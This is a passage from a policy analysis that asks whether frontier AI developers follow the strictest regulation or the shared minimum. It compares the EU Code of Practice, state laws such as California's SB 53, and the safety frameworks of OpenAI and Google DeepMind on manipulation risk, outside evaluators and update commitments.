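Requirements have grown mainly in reporting and checking, while the rules that were lost include those that would have limited what a developer could release. CSIS finds a similar pattern in state bills since 2024, where the heaviest proposals failed and more moderate ones that resemble companies' existing practice became law. A developer can accept a shorter reporting deadline without changing its product plans, but not a ban that a court could enforce.

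The state laws have not moved closer to the EU's rules in scope. None has lowered its computing threshold to the EU's level or added large-scale manipulation to the risks it covers, and New York moved further away when it removed distilled models from its law's coverage.

Three laws passed within about ten months are weak evidence of a lasting trend. Audit rules will be a useful test of whether it continues. Michigan's pending HB 4668 would require audits, while Massachusetts's S. 2630 would only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside auditor, as California does.

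## Do developers work to the strictest rule or to the shared minimum?

Developers seem to follow the strictest regime when deciding which risks a framework covers, but they stay closer to the minimum the regimes share when deciding how much to promise about outside testing. An established theory of how strict rules spread explains the broad coverage, and its limits help explain the cautious promises.

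### Two predictions

The political scientist David Vogel described the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California had set stricter limits on car exhaust than the federal government. Carmakers needed the state's buyers, so they learned to build cleaner cars, and other states later adopted California's limits. Companies that already met the strict rule also had a reason to support it elsewhere, because it would impose the same costs on their competitors. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while calling for a federal framework, which fits this account, though it may simply have thought the rules were good.

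Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, made a similar argument about the EU in a 2012 article and in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that companies apply a jurisdiction's rules worldwide when five conditions hold:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
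- The rules concern something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
- Splitting the product or practice by region costs more than meeting the strict standard everywhere.

The rival prediction is that a company will apply worldwide only the requirements that all the regimes share, and will meet stricter ones only where the law imposes them. The "minimum" therefore describes only the common part of its work. For example, a developer might publish a general framework covering California's ten subjects and give the AI Office a much fuller one.

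Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's conditions to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), before the EU had settled its rules for general-purpose models. They expected companies to apply at least some of the EU's AI rules outside Europe, especially large American technology companies with products the EU classed as high-risk. They also noted that splitting a product costs more when a rule affects an early stage of development, such as training, than when a company can adapt a finished system.

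Later writers have been more doubtful. Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) that the AI Act could spread the EU's product safety methods without spreading equally strong protection for fundamental rights. CSIS thinks the frontier rules probably evolved together rather than spreading from Brussels, because the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on several of them at once. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code. The computing threshold in most state bills comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which also influenced the EU's negotiators.

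CSIS's account makes the two predictions harder to test, because a company may appear to follow the Code when the Code's drafters had copied the company's practices. A fair test therefore needs a practice that the Code calls for, that state laws do not, and that not all companies had already adopted.

### What is costly to split?

The EU meets Bradford's first four conditions reasonably well. Its market is large, its rules are stricter than the states' on most points, and its consumers can't move to another jurisdiction to suit an AI company. The AI Office's capacity as a regulator is less certain, because it could not impose fines before August 2026. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Whether the EU meets the fifth condition depends on what a company would have to split between markets.

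Training a frontier model is so expensive that it would make little sense for a developer to train separate models for different jurisdictions. Anything the developer builds into the weights, such as refusing questions about nerve agents, is therefore present everywhere the model is used. Security for the weights is just as hard to vary by jurisdiction, because a thief who copies them from a server in Texas gets the same model that Europeans use.

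Google DeepMind's framework fits this prediction. It sets no regional limit on the stronger security level added in version 3.1. However, Google may accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. That could lower its security towards that of the least careful competitor, even if the strictest law requires more.

The software around a model is much easier to vary by region than the model itself. A developer can change a filter, switch off a feature or postpone a launch in one region.

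A test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus gives the same result wherever the customers live. A company that runs the test for the EU's AI Office can use the result in California at almost no extra cost. Running a separate safety process for each place would save money only if the company skipped the EU's tests on models it never sells in the EU.

The company could also release its model at different times in different markets. Suppose outside evaluators need 20 business days, the period the Code suggests, and a competitor is about to launch. The company could release in the United States immediately and in Europe four weeks later. It would run the same tests for both markets, but Americans would be using the model before the evaluators had finished.

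A developer can limit a promise in its framework document to Europe by adding the words "for EU purposes". It has good reason to do so, because the state laws require it to comply with the framework it publishes. Bradford's fifth condition therefore fails for the document, so her theory gives no reason to expect one strict text everywhere.

Each authority has its own definition of an incident and its own deadline, so companies file separate incident reports. The reports draw on the same investigation, which the company will probably complete in time for the shortest deadline, even if it then waits until day 15 to file in California. OpenAI promises to report "within the required deadlines", so it can file each report on its own timetable. The state reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check what companies do in practice.

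Public documents will tend to make developers look closer to the shared minimum than they are. The public framework is the easiest part to split into separate versions for different laws, and companies do most of their testing and security work out of sight.

### The test on harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is a good test because signatories of the Code must assess it and the state laws don't mention it. A developer that worked only to the shared minimum would leave it out of a framework published for California. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI, which all signed at least the chapter of the Code that requires this assessment, include harmful manipulation in their public accounts of their frameworks. Meta, which didn't sign, doesn't mention it in its framework announcement.

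OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a category of risk in its first version, in December 2023, but dropped it in the April 2025 version. The Code is probably the main reason manipulation appeared in OpenAI's compliance framework a year later, which makes its inclusion particularly informative.

The strictest rule has had less influence on what OpenAI says about the risk. For each systemic risk that a signatory identifies, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for five kinds of analysis:

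- gathering information that doesn't depend on the model
- testing the model
- modelling how the harm could happen
- estimating the risk
- monitoring the model after release

OpenAI says it currently estimates the probability and severity of CBRN, cyber and loss of control risks. It leaves manipulation off that list and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". Its manipulation section refers to "this risk tier" but doesn't define one.

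The field's newness doesn't fully explain the gap. OpenAI also calls most of its loss of control tiers exploratory, yet it publishes three of them, with examples of what a model at each tier could do.

OpenAI's stronger argument is that monitoring after release works better than testing before it for many of these risks. An influence operation might use thousands of accounts to send individually harmless messages. A test of one conversation would miss the pattern, but the developer could find it in its usage records. The Code's preamble leaves some room for this argument, since it welcomes alternative methods that a provider can show are at least as safe and more efficient.

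But monitoring starts only after people have access to the model, and it works only on services that the developer can observe. If a thief ran a stolen copy, OpenAI would have no usage records to examine. The Code also treats monitoring as an addition to testing, so a signatory that relied mainly on monitoring would need to show that it worked at least as well.

Google goes further in its public text. It has a critical capability level for manipulation, the kind of threshold at which it expects a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, with severe additional harm as a reasonable result. Google then works through these steps:

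1. It sets an earlier alert threshold, so that it has warning before a model reaches the critical level.
2. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response.
3. At the critical level, Google develops safeguards and tests how well they hold up.
4. It writes a safety case, which is an argument, open to checking, that the remaining risk is acceptable.
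5. An internal body must accept that argument before a general release.

Google's text is much closer to the Code than OpenAI's, but it still isn't clearly a "measurable" tier. Google doesn't say how many people's beliefs a model would have to change, or by how much. It also sets a lower level of "significant" harm for CBRN and misalignment, but not for manipulation.

Google and OpenAI both describe their work on manipulation as exploratory, subject to further research and open to substantial change. Google's document applies this caveat to a stated threshold. OpenAI published a nearly identical caveat about six weeks later but included no threshold. It may have adapted Google's sentence, or it may have removed a tier from an earlier draft. If it adapted the sentence, Google's example may have influenced OpenAI's text as well as the Code, which would support CSIS's account of regimes and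 companies evolving together.

In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says its compliance framework has a tiered system for the risks it assesses. That implies tiers for manipulation, though the Hub doesn't describe them. Like OpenAI, Anthropic covers manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators but not in the thresholds in its voluntary policy.

The EU rule has led three companies to address a subject in documents that Californians can read and, to some extent, enforce. The documents cover it in different depth, even though all three companies signed the same commitments.

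### The test on outside evaluators

The Code generally requires independent testing, while California's SB 53 requires developers only to describe their approach to it. Developers' published frameworks are close to the California standard on this point.

OpenAI "may" obtain input from outside experts. Google states in its overview that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate". The word "required" is useful to a company with several regulators because it makes the commitment depend on the rules in each place. Google's sentence covers an independent test where the Code calls for one but adds no duty where a state leaves the matter to the developer, so Google can publish the same text everywhere without applying the EU rule elsewhere.

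Elsewhere Google refers to outside experts "as needed". The GovAI post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this wording because readers can't tell when experts would take part, what they would do or what information they would receive. It concludes that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic's voluntary policy is more specific. Version 3.4 of the Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has sections on how to select external reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain. These reviewers examine Anthropic's Risk Reports and can challenge the company's reasoning about its models, but reviewing a report does not replace the independent model testing that the Code requires.

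Companies had already resisted the Code's rule on outside evaluators in Europe. CSIS reports that industry thought the rule went beyond the AI Act. A company that objected to it there has little reason to volunteer the same commitment to California's attorney general.

On outside testing, companies' practice looks rather better than their promises. Anthropic has worked with the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. According to CSIS, CAISI has also agreed to evaluate models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. xAI's public framework no longer describes outside testing, so anyone relying on it alone would get the wrong impression.

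These agreements show why "may" in a framework is weak evidence that a company does nothing, but they don't show that the companies meet the Code's standard everywhere. They concern frontier capabilities and national security, so CAISI may test thoroughly for cyberattacks and never look at manipulation. The public also can't tell from the existence of an agreement whether the evaluators were given enough time or a version of the model without its safeguards.

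### The test on EU-only update promises

California requires a yearly review of the framework. The Code also requires a plan to correct lapses and an early review when there is reason for doubt. OpenAI and Google have handled these extra duties very differently.

OpenAI limits its remediation plan to the Code, and one of its promises to reassess models covers only those subject to the AI Act. Such regional wording is to be expected, since a document is easy to split.

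The limit may matter less in practice than in court. Suppose OpenAI sells a model in both Europe and California, then learns that a new tool has made the model much better at hacking. OpenAI must reassess the model for Europe, and the result will be just as true in California. It would need a good explanation for adding a safeguard in Europe but not in California. American users would probably benefit from the EU promise even if their Attorney General couldn't enforce it. They wouldn't get that benefit from a model sold only in the United States.

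Google DeepMind uses the Code's trigger for an early review without limiting it to any region. Its reviews cover whether the framework is still suitable and whether Google has followed it. Google also says it will reassess later versions of a model if new capabilities could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risks. The Code's wording on reassessment is much the same, and Google applies this commitment wherever it releases the model.

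Google leaves out some of the Code's harder parts. Its trigger for a new critical capability assessment is a material gain in capability, whereas the Code also covers other triggers, such as a new use of an unchanged model. Google says incidents may lead it to update its assessments, but it doesn't promise to update them, or to write a remediation plan when it finds it has broken its own framework.

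Both companies signed the Code and sell in much the same markets, so the law alone can't explain the difference. The design of the documents probably matters. OpenAI names each law and assigns duties to separate companies, so a clause limited to Europe fits easily. Google names no law in its framework, so a regional exception would stand out.

| Subject | The Code's demand | OpenAI's public text | Google's public text |
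|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Scenarios, tests, risk estimates and measurable tiers | Names the risk, but gives no tiers and doesn't list it among the risks it estimates | One exploratory threshold, with safeguards attached |
| Outside evaluators | Independent tests for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | "May" seek outside input | Involves outsiders where required or appropriate |
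| Early review and remedies | Early review if there is reason for doubt; a plan to correct lapses | Yearly review; remediation plan for the Code only | Early review everywhere; no promise of a remediation plan |

### What outside assessments add

Most published comparisons with the Code are older than the documents that companies now use. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the Code's measures with each company's text, subject by subject. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) covered thresholds, its *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) covered safeguards, and a third table covered governance.

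The comparison also included three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but listed no framework for any of them. The theory predicts that EU rules would influence these three only if they needed the European market enough to accept those rules.

The other five companies' frameworks dated from April to September 2025, and each company has since replaced its text or added a second document. A gap in the older texts therefore doesn't show how a company later chose to meet the Code. The comparison is still a useful baseline because it records which texts were current soon after the companies signed.

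Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also compared public frameworks with the Code in 2025 and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment. The Code's drafters had the companies' existing frameworks to refer to, so it is hard to tell from this alignment whether companies had moved towards the Code or the drafters had followed company practice.

The GovAI post is newer and deals only with Google. It finds that the company doesn't explain the difference between "significant" and "severe" CBRN harm, a subject that every regime covers. This is a useful check on the three tests above, because if Google is vague about biological weapons as well as outside evaluators, its vagueness can't simply be a way to avoid duties that exist only in Europe.

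A public framework could contain more than Google's and OpenAI's do. The example framework by METR (2025) has a section on when the developer expects its models to reach higher risk tiers, which neither company includes in its public text.

### How much can the public texts prove?

OpenAI's fuller EU document could contain detailed manipulation tiers and a firm rule on evaluators. If so, the company would meet the strict rule in that document but publish something closer to the shared minimum, and each prediction would be correct for one of the two documents.

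What a developer does may also differ from what it writes, since it may run tests it never promised or promise tests it runs badly. The comparisons above cover two companies closely and a few others in outline, which is too small a sample to separate the effect of the law from the habits of particular legal teams. The Google and OpenAI documents date from April and May 2026, before the Commission could impose fines, so later editions may be stricter.

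The following observations would be better evidence than another close reading of the same texts.

| What to watch | Would favour the strictest rule | Would favour the shared minimum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's next framework | Measurable tiers for manipulation | The risk remains listed without tiers |
| Reports on models sold only in the United States | Manipulation tests and independent evaluators, as for models sold in Europe | Neither appears, although both appear for models sold in Europe |
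| Launch dates | One date for all regions, after the Code's tests are complete | An American launch while evaluators are still working on the European one |
| Incident reports | California receives its report within 72 hours, along with New York | California receives it near day 15 |
| Meta's framework | Meta adds manipulation without signing the Code | Meta continues to leave it out |

Launch dates would be particularly informative, because they are public and a company can't change them by careful drafting. But a model might reach Europe late because of privacy law or a shortage of computing power, so an outsider would also want to know when the evaluators started and finished. The Code doesn't require a signatory to publish those evaluation dates.
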